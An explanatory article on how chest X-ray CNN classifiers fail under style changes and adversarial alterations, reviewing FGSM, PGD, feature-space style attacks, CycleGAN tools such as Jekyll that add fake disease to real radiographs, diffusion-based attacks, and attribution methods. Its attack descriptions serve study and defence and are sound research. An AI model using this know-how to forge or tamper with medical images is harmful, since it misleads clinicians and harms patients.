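# Which regions of a chest radiograph drive a CNN's errors under style changes, and what attribution maps can show

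## Chest radiograph classifiers and images altered to mislead them

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that scores a chest X-ray for each of a list of findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Many of these programs are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a family of models for recognising images. A CNN can give a wrong answer when someone changes an image's style (its texture, contrast or overall tone) but not its content (the anatomy and any signs of disease). To find which parts of the chest drove such an error, people often use an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to the model's score. How much the map can help depends on how the classifier turns pixels into scores and on how the alteration changed those pixels.

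### From X-ray to score

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the chest and records what comes out on the other side. Bone and fluid absorb much of the beam and appear light, while air absorbs little, so healthy lungs appear dark. Many diseases change this pattern. In pneumonia, the air sacs of the lung fill with pus or fluid, and a patch that should be dark turns hazy and pale (Siddiqi and Javaid, 2024, *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*). Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) whitens the bottom of the lung field, and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) widens the pale shape in the middle. These signs reach the classifier as differences in grey level, which a change of contrast or tone also alters.

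A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of numbers. The networks in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) took images of 320 × 320 pixels, or about 100,000 numbers each. The first layer of a CNN slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large values along vertical edges, such as the border of the heart. The values from all positions form a feature map. Later layers apply their own filters to earlier feature maps, so they respond to combinations of features, progressing from edges to textures to larger shapes. The weights come from training, which adjusts them until the network makes fewer errors on labelled examples.

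Between these layers, pooling shrinks the feature maps by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small neighbourhood. This saves computation and makes the result less sensitive to exact position, but it also discards detail about location. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) stored their radiographs at 1024 × 1024 pixels and produced disease heat maps of 32 × 32 cells, so each cell covered 32 × 32 pixels, an area that can contain a small nodule.

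At the end, the network typically condenses each of the last feature maps to a single number $x_k$ and computes a weighted sum for each finding $c$:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,x_k$$

The result $z_c$ is the raw score, or logit, and can take any value. The sigmoid function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1, which users read as a probability. A decision threshold then turns the probability into a yes or no.

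It matters which of these outputs one studies, because a change in the raw score has less effect on the probability when the probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A raw score of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60, so the program reports the finding. If an alteration lowers the raw score by 0.8, to −0.4, the probability falls to 0.40 and the program no longer reports the finding. The same drop from a raw score of 4.4 lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.97, and the program still reports the finding.

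### Several labels, two kinds of error

Classifiers of everyday photographs usually pick one class per image, but a patient can have several diseases at once. A chest classifier therefore gives each finding its own raw score and sigmoid, and the probabilities need not add up to one. Altering an image can change the answer for one finding without changing the others, so a description of an error is incomplete unless it names the finding.

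A classifier can make two kinds of error on each finding. A false negative is a finding that is present but scores below the threshold. If the classifier misses a collapsed lung, for example, treatment may be delayed. A false positive is a finding that is absent but scores above the threshold, and it may send a healthy patient for unnecessary scans. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A threshold of 0.5 is conventional, but the sensible setting depends on the disease.

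Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of diseased images the program flags against the share of healthy images it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

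A study that reports only AUROC before and after an alteration can miss errors that the alteration causes. For example, if an alteration lowers the raw score for effusion by the same amount in every radiograph, the ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But every true effusion that scored just above the threshold becomes a false negative.

### ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert

Much of the research uses two public collections. One is ChestX-ray14, which Wang and colleagues built at the US National Institutes of Health by extending their earlier ChestX-ray8. It holds 112,120 frontal radiographs. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) reports that they come from 30,805 patients. The collection has 14 disease labels, and 60,412 of the images have none of them. Images often have more than one label. Of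 the 13,307 images with the label "effusion", 9,348 have at least one other.

Software labelled these images by extracting disease names from the written reports, leaving out mentions that were negated or uncertain. When Wang and colleagues tested the eight-disease version of the software against reports annotated by humans, 90% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found 91% of the labels it should have found, but only 62% for nodules. Some of a classifier's apparent errors on this dataset are therefore labelling errors. A radiologist also drew 1,600 boxes around disease on 983 of the images, which researchers can compare with heat maps.

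CheXpert is larger, with 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. It also has 14 labels, but the list is different and includes "support devices" (tubes, pacemakers and the like) and "no finding". Software again took the labels from reports, but this time it marked uncertain findings separately. This matters because uncertain labels can outnumber positive ones. For consolidation, a region of lung filled with something other than air, 12.8% of the training studies are labelled uncertain and only 6.8% positive.

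Irvin and colleagues had five radiologists label 500 test studies from the images and took the majority vote as the truth. Their best model reached an AUROC of 0.97 for pleural effusion and 0.85 for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. It did better than each of three other radiologists on effusion, cardiomegaly and edema, though not better than their majority vote, and all three beat it on atelectasis. Irvin and colleagues reported no test of statistical significance for this comparison. The scores are respectable, but they only measure performance on ordinary images, not on images altered on purpose.

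### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the classic form the alteration is tiny, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why that can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel is shifted by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, each shift contributes very little, but together they raise the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. With 102,400 pixels, an invented average weight of 0.01 and a shift of one grey level out of 255, the score rises by about 4. Shifting each pixel the opposite way would lower a raw score of 2 to −2, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. The effects of random noise of the same size would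 mostly cancel out.

Real CNNs are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the error worse:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

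Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $J$ the error that training is meant to reduce. The method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in many small steps, and after each one it brings the image back within the permitted distance from the original if it has gone too far. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard strong attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

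Both methods need the gradient, so both need the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's output. If the output includes scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the scores change. If the output is only a yes or no, the attacker has to use trial and error. A black-box attacker can also build the altered image on a substitute model, but it may not work on the target.

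Altered images mislead the network they were built on far more often than they mislead another network. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 to classify images as disease or no disease, then attacked them on 200 test images. Accuracy was 70 to 73% on the unaltered images, and five white-box gradient attacks reduced it to 1% or less. When the team built altered images on one network and tested them on the other, accuracy fell only to between 43 and 59%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test set is small and the task is much coarser than assigning 14 separate labels.

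The same experiment included two alterations that use no gradient, blurring the image and reducing its contrast. In the white-box table, accuracy was 3 to 6% under blur and 10 to 41% under reduced contrast, which is hard to reconcile with Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' description of this group of attacks as almost unsuccessful. Unlike the images produced by the gradient attacks, most of these look altered to the naked eye.

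Style changes can also exceed the cap that FGSM and PGD normally place on how much any single pixel may change. The cap is a proxy for the image still looking the same. Dimming a whole radiograph exceeds it, yet a radiologist may read the dimmed image without trouble. Mądry and colleagues used the cap themselves but named broader notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research.

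### How similar are two images?

Two measures of similarity recur in work on altered images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same place in both images on three counts: average brightness, contrast, and whether light and dark fall in the same pattern. For windows $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

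where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Averaging over all windows gives one number, and 1 means identical. SSIM mixes look with structure. Halve the contrast of a window around the same average brightness and, ignoring the constants, SSIM drops to 0.8, although every edge is still in its place.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares what two images produce inside a neural network. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it, LPIPS feeds both images through a network trained on everyday photographs, scales the activations at several layers by a learned weight for each channel, averages the differences over all positions and adds up the layers. A lower number means the images are more alike. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgments and found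 that distances of this kind match them much better than SSIM does. Their judges were online workers comparing 64-pixel-wide patches of ordinary photographs, so a low LPIPS between two radiographs is weak evidence that a faint nodule has survived.

Neither measure shows whether the classifier will fail. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on seven models using four medical datasets, including CheXpert, and found almost no correlation between SSIM and the share of images on which the attack succeeded. The models were trained on everyday photographs and not fine-tuned on medical images, so the result is only suggestive for working chest classifiers.

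### Three separate questions

If someone restyles a radiograph and the classifier stops reporting a pneumonia that is plainly there, three questions arise. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Where did the image change? A difference map, which records how much each pixel moved, addresses this one.
2. Where does the model draw its evidence? This is the question for an attribution map.
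3. Which regional change caused the error? This asks how much of the change in the raw score comes from restyling a given region, which is that region's regional influence.

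## What a style change is, and how it makes a classifier fail

These questions all rest on the assumption that a radiograph's style can be changed without changing its content. Whether it can depends on how style is defined. Computer scientists usually define it by statistics of a CNN's feature maps. This definition works well for paintings and photographs, but less well for lungs, where fine texture can be a sign of disease.

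### Style as activation statistics

The definition comes from style transfer, a technique that redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, passed both pictures through a trained CNN and compared the feature maps. For content they compared the maps position by position. For style they used a summary that ignores position, called the Gram matrix. A layer has one feature map, or channel, for each of its filters. If $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$, and there are $N$ positions, then, up to a constant, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

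$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry in a Gram matrix is large when two channels are active in the same places. Suppose one channel has activations 1, 3, 5, 7 at four positions and another has 0, 0, 1, 1. Their entry is (0 + 0 + 5 + 7)/4 = 3. If the second channel is 1, 1, 0, 0 instead, the entry drops to 1. But shuffling the positions in the same way for both channels doesn't change the entry, because the sum runs over all positions. A Gram matrix can therefore describe a painter's brushwork without recording the painting's subject.

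Gatys and colleagues started from an image of random noise and adjusted it until its content matched the photograph and its Gram matrices matched the painting. This was slow. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, found that a much smaller summary is enough: the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel. Their operation, AdaIN for short, takes the activations $B^{p}$ of a content image and gives each channel $c$ the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in a style image $q$:

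$$B^{\text{new}}_c = \sigma^{q}_c\left(\frac{B^{p}_c-\mu^{p}_c}{\sigma^{p}_c}\right)+\mu^{q}_c$$

For example, the channel with activations 1, 3, 5, 7 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24. Suppose the style image has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.47 in this channel. Subtracting the old mean gives −3, −1, 1, 3. Doubling these values to match the new standard deviation gives −6, −2, 2, 6, and adding the new mean gives 4, 8, 12, 16. The activations keep their order and equal spacing, so the pattern is unchanged, but the mean and standard deviation are different. A second network, the decoder, then turns the altered activations back into an image.

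The Gram matrix records how much channels coincide, but AdaIN discards this information. The channels 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 have the same mean and spread, so AdaIN treats them as having the same style, although they coincide with the first channel to different degrees. Both summaries pool over the whole image, so it is hard to trace an error to one region.

The same arithmetic applied directly to pixels is an ordinary brightness and contrast adjustment, and it also changes the activation statistics. If the weights of a first-layer filter add up to zero, as those of an edge filter can, adding the same amount to every pixel does not change the filter's output, but doubling the contrast doubles it everywhere. So a technician who changes the contrast of a radiograph also changes the spread of activations in every such channel.

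### An attack that searches over style

Since style can be described by a list of numbers, an attacker can search for numbers that make a classifier fail. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) did this for everyday photographs in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*. They computed activations with the first layers of VGG-19, a CNN trained on photographs, and trained a decoder to turn altered activations into natural-looking images. For training, they paired images from the same class and used AdaIN to give the first image's activations the statistics of the second's. They trained the decoder to produce an image whose activations matched these altered activations, and whose activation means and spreads matched those of the second image at several layers.

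The procedure assumes that two images of the same class share their content, so any difference between them is style. This is roughly true of two photographs of goldfish. But two radiographs labelled "effusion" come from different patients, with different hearts, different amounts of fluid and often other diseases as well, so a decoder trained on such pairs could learn to treat disease as style.

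In the attack itself, the encoder and decoder stay fixed. Each channel gets two adjustable numbers, $\tau^{\mu}_c$ for the mean and $\tau^{\sigma}_c$ for the spread:

$$B^{\text{new}}_c = e^{\tau^{\sigma}_c}(B_c-\mu_c)+e^{\tau^{\mu}_c}\mu_c$$

When the attack aimed for any wrong answer, Xu and colleagues kept both numbers between −ln 1.5 and ln 1.5, so it could multiply a channel's mean or spread by anything from two thirds to 1.5. Multiplying the example channel's mean by 1.5 and its spread by two thirds would turn 1, 3, 5, 7 into 4, 5.3, 6.7, 8. The attack adjusts all the channels together, following the gradient of the target classifier's error, with a penalty if the decoded image fails to reproduce the intended activations. In a second version, the attacker supplies several images as style prototypes, and the search mixes their statistics.

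The style attack sharply reduced accuracy, even for classifiers hardened against pixel attacks. One such classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 51% accurate on clean images, 12.5% under PGD and 1.25% under the style attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, a classifier with the defence developed by Mądry and colleagues was 41% accurate under PGD but only 7% under the style attack.

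As a control, Xu and colleagues also passed images through the encoder and decoder without changing any statistics. Accuracy was 54% on ImageNet and 77% on CIFAR-10, about the same as for the original images. So the search over style caused the errors, not the decoder's imperfect reconstruction.

However, the decoder accounted for much of the change in the pixels. In the same ImageNet test, the average distance from the original images (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) was 44.7 when the decoder only reconstructed them and 54.9 under the full attack. A difference map of such an attack would show a lot of reconstruction error unrelated to the wrong answer.

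Xu and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes by showing 110 participants pairs of original and attacked photographs for three seconds and asking which looked realistic. On average, participants picked the attacked one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. This is decent evidence that the images look natural at a glance, but not that a small diagnostic detail would survive.

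Training on style-attacked images helped a little. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 73%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 82%. Training on PGD images, which have small pixel changes, lowered the success rate only to 94%, so robustness to such changes evidently carries over poorly to style.

### Which alterations of a radiograph count

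Activation statistics do not separate style from content cleanly. When Xu and colleagues changed only the channel means of their images, the background and overall colour tone shifted. Changing only the spreads altered relative colour, but also the shape of the object. They judged this by eye from a few examples. A slight change in outline hardly matters in a photograph of a dog, but on a radiograph it could make the heart look wider, which is a sign of disease.

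Radiographs therefore also need a clinical test. An alteration is a style change if it leaves the anatomy unchanged and a competent reader would report the same findings as before. The statistics show how the image was altered, but not whether the alteration passes this test.

A new detector or contrast setting normally counts as a style change. Two machines can give the same chest a different brightness, sharpness and grain without moving a rib or hiding an effusion. However, a change that only alters grey levels can still remove content. Suppose a faint nodule has a grey level of 182 and the lung around it 178. Compressing the contrast tenfold and rounding to whole numbers turns both into 18, so the nodule disappears and no later adjustment can bring it back.

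Fine lung texture is a harder case because the texture may itself be the finding. For *CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), a study described below, a consultant radiologist picked out the phrases in radiology reports that point to particular diseases. The phrases for lung opacities include "ground-glass opacity", a haze through which the vessels remain visible, and "reticulonodular pattern", a mesh of fine lines and small dots. A Gram matrix would register both as texture. But if an alteration smooths away the mesh, it has changed the image's content, and a classifier that then stops reporting pneumonia has responded correctly to the image it received.

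Some studies use the word "style" for disease itself. Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Jekyll*, describe a tool that takes a patient's radiograph and produces a version with a disease of the attacker's choice. They call the disease the style and the patient's identity the content. The tool builds on CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without needing matched pairs. One generator network turns healthy radiographs into diseased ones and another turns diseased ones into healthy ones, while two further networks try to tell the results from real images. Training also requires that an image translated there and back should resemble the original:

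$$F(G(x)) \approx x$$

where $G$ adds the disease and $F$ removes it.

Mangaokar and colleagues found that this alone was not enough, because the generator could nearly copy its input without being penalized. They added one penalty for outputs in which a separate classifier failed to find the intended disease, and another for losing features that identify the patient. They trained the tool on ChestX-ray14 to add an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion. They report that the medical professionals in their user study found the fake disease convincing and could not tell fake images from real ones.

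This is not a style change under the clinical test. A classifier that reports an enlarged heart in such an image has read the image correctly but is wrong about the patient, and the same is true of a radiologist who agrees with it. The error comes from the input data, so it should not be attributed to a weakness in the classifier.

CoRPA is even further from a style change. Rafferty and colleagues reduced each radiology report to a list of 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule" or "fluid", each marked present or absent. They altered the list, rewrote the report to match, and generated a new image from it with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model they had adapted to chest radiographs. Some alterations swapped one sign of a disease for another sign of the same disease, and others added signs of a second disease. They made 14,360 new images from 3,590 test radiographs.

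Across seven classifiers, the attack succeeded on an average of 47% of the images with an alternative sign of the same disease and 88% of those with signs of a second disease. The second figure depends on a strict rule that counted a classifier as correct only if it ranked the original and second diseases as its top two. In both cases, the findings differ from the original by design. The model also generates the image from the report, not from the patient's radiograph, so the ribs, heart and lungs may not be in their original positions. Subtracting one image from the other would therefore not yield a meaningful difference map.

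### Why a CNN may be sensitive to style

Part of the reason is how the last layer computes the raw score. In many CNNs, including the ResNet and DenseNet families, each number $x_k$ that enters the score is the mean of a channel, one of the two statistics that AdaIN changes. If a channel has a weight of −0.2 and its mean rises from 4 to 10, the raw score falls by 1.2, even if the pattern within the channel stays the same.

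An attacker usually changes statistics in the input or the early layers, and later layers can weaken or strengthen the effect. Batch normalisation, which both families use between layers, does not remove the effect, because it rescales each channel by a mean and a spread stored during training. An image with unusual statistics therefore still has unusual statistics afterwards. Rescaling each image by its own mean and spread would cancel a uniform shift, but it would also discard any diagnostic information in that shift.

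This shows that style can affect the score, but not that trained networks rely on it much. The best-known evidence of such reliance is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues. They used style transfer to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. CNNs mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many later studies treated this texture bias as settled.

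Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer carried over colours and pieces of outline along with texture, and that it spread the texture over both the object and the background. A network that adds up evidence from all positions would therefore receive far more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

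Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. To disrupt local shape, they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt only the overall shape, they used a 3 × 3 grid. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained on 800 photographs from 16 categories. Twenty people took part. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design but were trained differently.

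| | Texture removed | Local shape disrupted | Overall shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% | 97% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% | 94% |

Local shape clearly matters most to these networks, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the texture-bias claim. But removing texture still lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, compared with 2% for people. One weakness of the test is that a ResNet-50 already classified most of the photographs with high confidence.

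Removing texture shows whether a network can classify images without it, whereas a style attack supplies misleading texture. A network that can classify images without texture may still be misled by it. The older experiment, despite its flaws, is closer to an attack in this respect, but neither experiment shows how a network responds to texture that someone has optimised against it.

Burgert and colleagues extended the test to five medical datasets, training a ResNet-50 from scratch on each. Their main result, that medical classifiers depend heavily on colour, cannot apply to radiographs, which are grey. Removing texture reduced performance moderately on images of tissue slides and blood cells, but only a little on images of retinas and skin. They do not discuss the effect of texture on the chest radiographs separately. Because the results differ so much between kinds of medical image, chest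 classifiers may not behave like any of the others.

Zunaed, Haque and Hasan tried to make a classifier less sensitive to style so that it would work on radiographs from other hospitals. In *Learning to Generalize towards Unseen Domains via a Content-Aware Style Invariant Model for Disease Detection from Chest X-rays* (2023), they randomly changed the style of radiographs during training, both in the image and in the network's internal features. They also penalised the network when its features or predictions for the altered version differed from those for the original. Random style changes are a much weaker test than an attacker's search, so success on radiographs from other hospitals does not show that the classifier would resist a style attack. Fine lung texture is also a problem for this method, because if the random changes blur a reticulonodular pattern, training teaches the network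 to ignore a real sign.

### Style-like attacks on chest radiographs

Gu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Image Classification Attack Based on Texture Manipulation*, assume that medical classifiers rely more on texture than classifiers of everyday photographs do. Their attack combines CycleGAN, which they use to change an image's texture, with AdvGAN, which trains a generator to produce images that fool a given classifier. They report that it outperformed existing attacks on a public set of chest radiographs and a public set of skin images.

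They also describe the altered images as highly similar in content to the originals. For radiographs, a radiologist needs to confirm this, because Jekyll used the same CycleGAN approach to add disease. When a generator is trained to change a classifier's answer, the easiest way may be to draw the signs of a different diagnosis.

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, did ask a clinician. Their attack also uses Stable Diffusion, but unlike CoRPA it starts from the patient's own radiograph. An encoder compresses the radiograph into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$, called the latent. The attack mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

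$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

A smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise. The diffusion model then estimates the noise, guided by a text prompt, and the attack subtracts this estimate $\hat\epsilon$ to recover a latent, which a decoder turns back into a radiograph. Rearranging the equations shows how far the recovered latent $\hat z_0$ is from the original:

$$\hat z_0 - z_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

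If the estimate were perfect, the latent would return unchanged, so all the change comes from errors in the estimate, which the attack steers through the prompt. The factor in front limits how much an error can change the latent. It is 1/3 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.9 and 1 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.5.

The prompt is "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. The attack feeds the reconstructed radiograph to the classifier, computes how the classifier's output changes with the prompt's numerical representation, and adjusts the text encoder accordingly. The diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed. The attack is white-box, meaning it requires access to the classifier's internals.

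Pal and colleagues ran two versions of the attack. In the first, the classifier only detected whether atelectasis was present. Among the candidate images that flipped its answer, the attack kept the one closest to the original in pixel values. In the second, the classifier scored 15 labels, and the attack succeeded if the score for every disease present fell below its threshold. The other labels could change freely. This version penalized perceptual differences, computed with VGG-19.

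They attacked three CNN architectures and compared the results with those of other attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small pixel change that changes the model's output. The table gives the AUROC.

| Task and network | Unaltered | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Text-guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
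| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 labels, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 labels, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| 15 labels, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack gives the lowest value in every row. A value below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank healthy images above diseased ones. Its altered images were also the most similar to the originals, with an average SSIM of 0.908, against 0.849 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.812 for PGD. In the examples that Pal and colleagues show, the classifier labelled one radiograph with an effusion as emphysema, and three without any finding as consolidation, effusion and an enlarged heart, respectively.

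The comparison with PGD is weak evidence. White-box gradient attacks nearly always succeeded in Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' experiment, but in Pal and colleagues' experiment PGD barely affected the ResNet and the EfficientNet on atelectasis. One would expect this from a badly tuned attack, or from images generated using one network and tested on another. Pal and colleagues do not state how large a pixel change they allowed.

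Simple defences improved performance only slightly. For one classifier on the 15-label task, blurring the altered images raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Retraining with altered images raised it to 0.536 at best, far below the AUROC on unaltered images.

More importantly, a clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the 15-label task. If these figures hold, the attack preserved the clinical content of most images, so they pass the clinical test for a style change, although the attack never measures style and could in principle alter anything. For the roughly one in four images in the 15-label task whose interpretation changed, the attack may have added or removed signs of disease, and the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

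Pal and colleagues call the assessment behind these figures initial, and they recommend repeating it with several radiologists and measuring their agreement. They do not give the number of images, so 95.9% could be 47 out of 49 or 959 out of 1,000. They also do not report how often the clinician changed an interpretation when reading the same unaltered image twice, so some of the changed readings could be ordinary inconsistency. The 73.8% appears in the abstract, but only the 95.9% appears in the results section.

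It is also unclear which images Pal and colleagues used to compute the AUROC. They write that they retained successful samples for evaluation. In the atelectasis task, success means that every diseased image scores at or below 0.5 and every healthy image scores above it. If they had used only such images, every healthy image would outrank every diseased one and the AUROC would be 0. The reported values lie between 0.389 and 0.565, so they must have included other images, but they do not say which. They also do not report how often the attack succeeded. If the clinician saw only the successes, the 95.9% does not apply to the other images.

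The most serious gap in Pal and colleagues' study is that they report no control test with a neutral prompt. Encoding a radiograph, adding noise and decoding it will change the image even with a neutral prompt, because the noise estimate is never perfect. That change alone might confuse a classifier that depends on fine detail, so their results do not show how much of the damage comes from the optimised prompt and how much from reconstruction. Xu and colleagues ruled out the equivalent explanation by testing their decoder without an attack.

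Losing detail in reconstruction should push the AUROC towards 0.5, the value for guessing, but not well below it. The DenseNet and the EfficientNet fell to about 0.4 on atelectasis, which suggests that the optimised prompt contributed to the fall. This inference fails if the scored images were chosen because they were misclassified, since that selection alone can push the AUROC below 0.5. On the 15-label task, where the values are closer to 0.5, reconstruction could explain a larger part of the fall.

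Even with that control, the experiment would show only that the altered image as a whole misled the classifier. Pal and colleagues did not examine where in the chest the alterations were or which of them changed the scores, and they leave region-specific analysis to future work.

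## What an attribution map computes

Researchers usually compute an attribution map to break a classifier's answer down by region. Depending on the method, the map measures how sensitive the classifier's score is to a small change in a pixel, how much a pixel contributes compared with a reference image, or how much the score changes when a region is removed. A region can matter a lot by one measure and not at all by another.

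An invented classifier makes this easy to see. It measures the haze in the left lung, $L$, and in the right lung, $R$, and adds them to get its raw score for pneumonia, but the score cannot exceed 4:

$$z = \min(4,\; L+R)$$

Suppose a patient has a haze of 4 in the left lung and 2 in the right. The total is 6, but the score levels off at 4. The output of a real network can level off too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of a photograph classifier as a blank image gradually turns into a real one. The score for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes.

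### Input gradients

One of the earliest methods uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A CNN is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ its score is approximately so:

$$z(x) \approx z(x_0) + \sum_i g_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad g_i = \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}$$

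The gradient $g_i$ is the local weight of pixel $i$. If it is 0.02, brightening that pixel by one grey level raises the raw score by about 0.02. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so the map takes little compute and has the full resolution of the input.

FGSM uses the same numbers. For a single finding, the gradient of the error is the gradient of the score multiplied by a constant, so a gradient map shows where a tiny pixel change would have the most effect. This local sensitivity is different from the evidence behind the score. In the invented classifier, the score depends only on haze, but the gradient is zero for both lungs because slightly more or less haze leaves the total above 4. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value, a common variant, still gives zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a similar example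 with one input to argue that gradients are a poor measure of contribution.

The linear approximation also holds only near the original image. Dimming a radiograph or changing its texture can change the pixel values substantially, so the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the score for the altered one.

Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) notes that such a map does not distinguish pixels that support a finding from pixels that count against it. Keeping the sign only partly solves this, because the sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the model's score for the finding. Air that has leaked around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) looks dark, so a negative gradient there can mean that the darkness supports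 the finding.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that does not get stuck where the score is flat. Integrated gradients starts from a reference image $x'$, called the baseline, which is meant to contain no evidence. It blends the baseline into the radiograph $x$ in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient of each pixel by the total change in that pixel:

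$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the invented classifier, the baseline has no haze. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the haze rises to 4 in the left lung and 2 in the right, and the total reaches the limit of 4 when $\alpha$ is 2/3. The gradient for each lung is 1 until then and 0 afterwards, so its average over the path is 2/3. Multiplying that average by each lung's final haze gives an attribution of 2.67 for the left lung and 1.33 for the right.

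These add up to 4, the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = z(x) - z(x')$$

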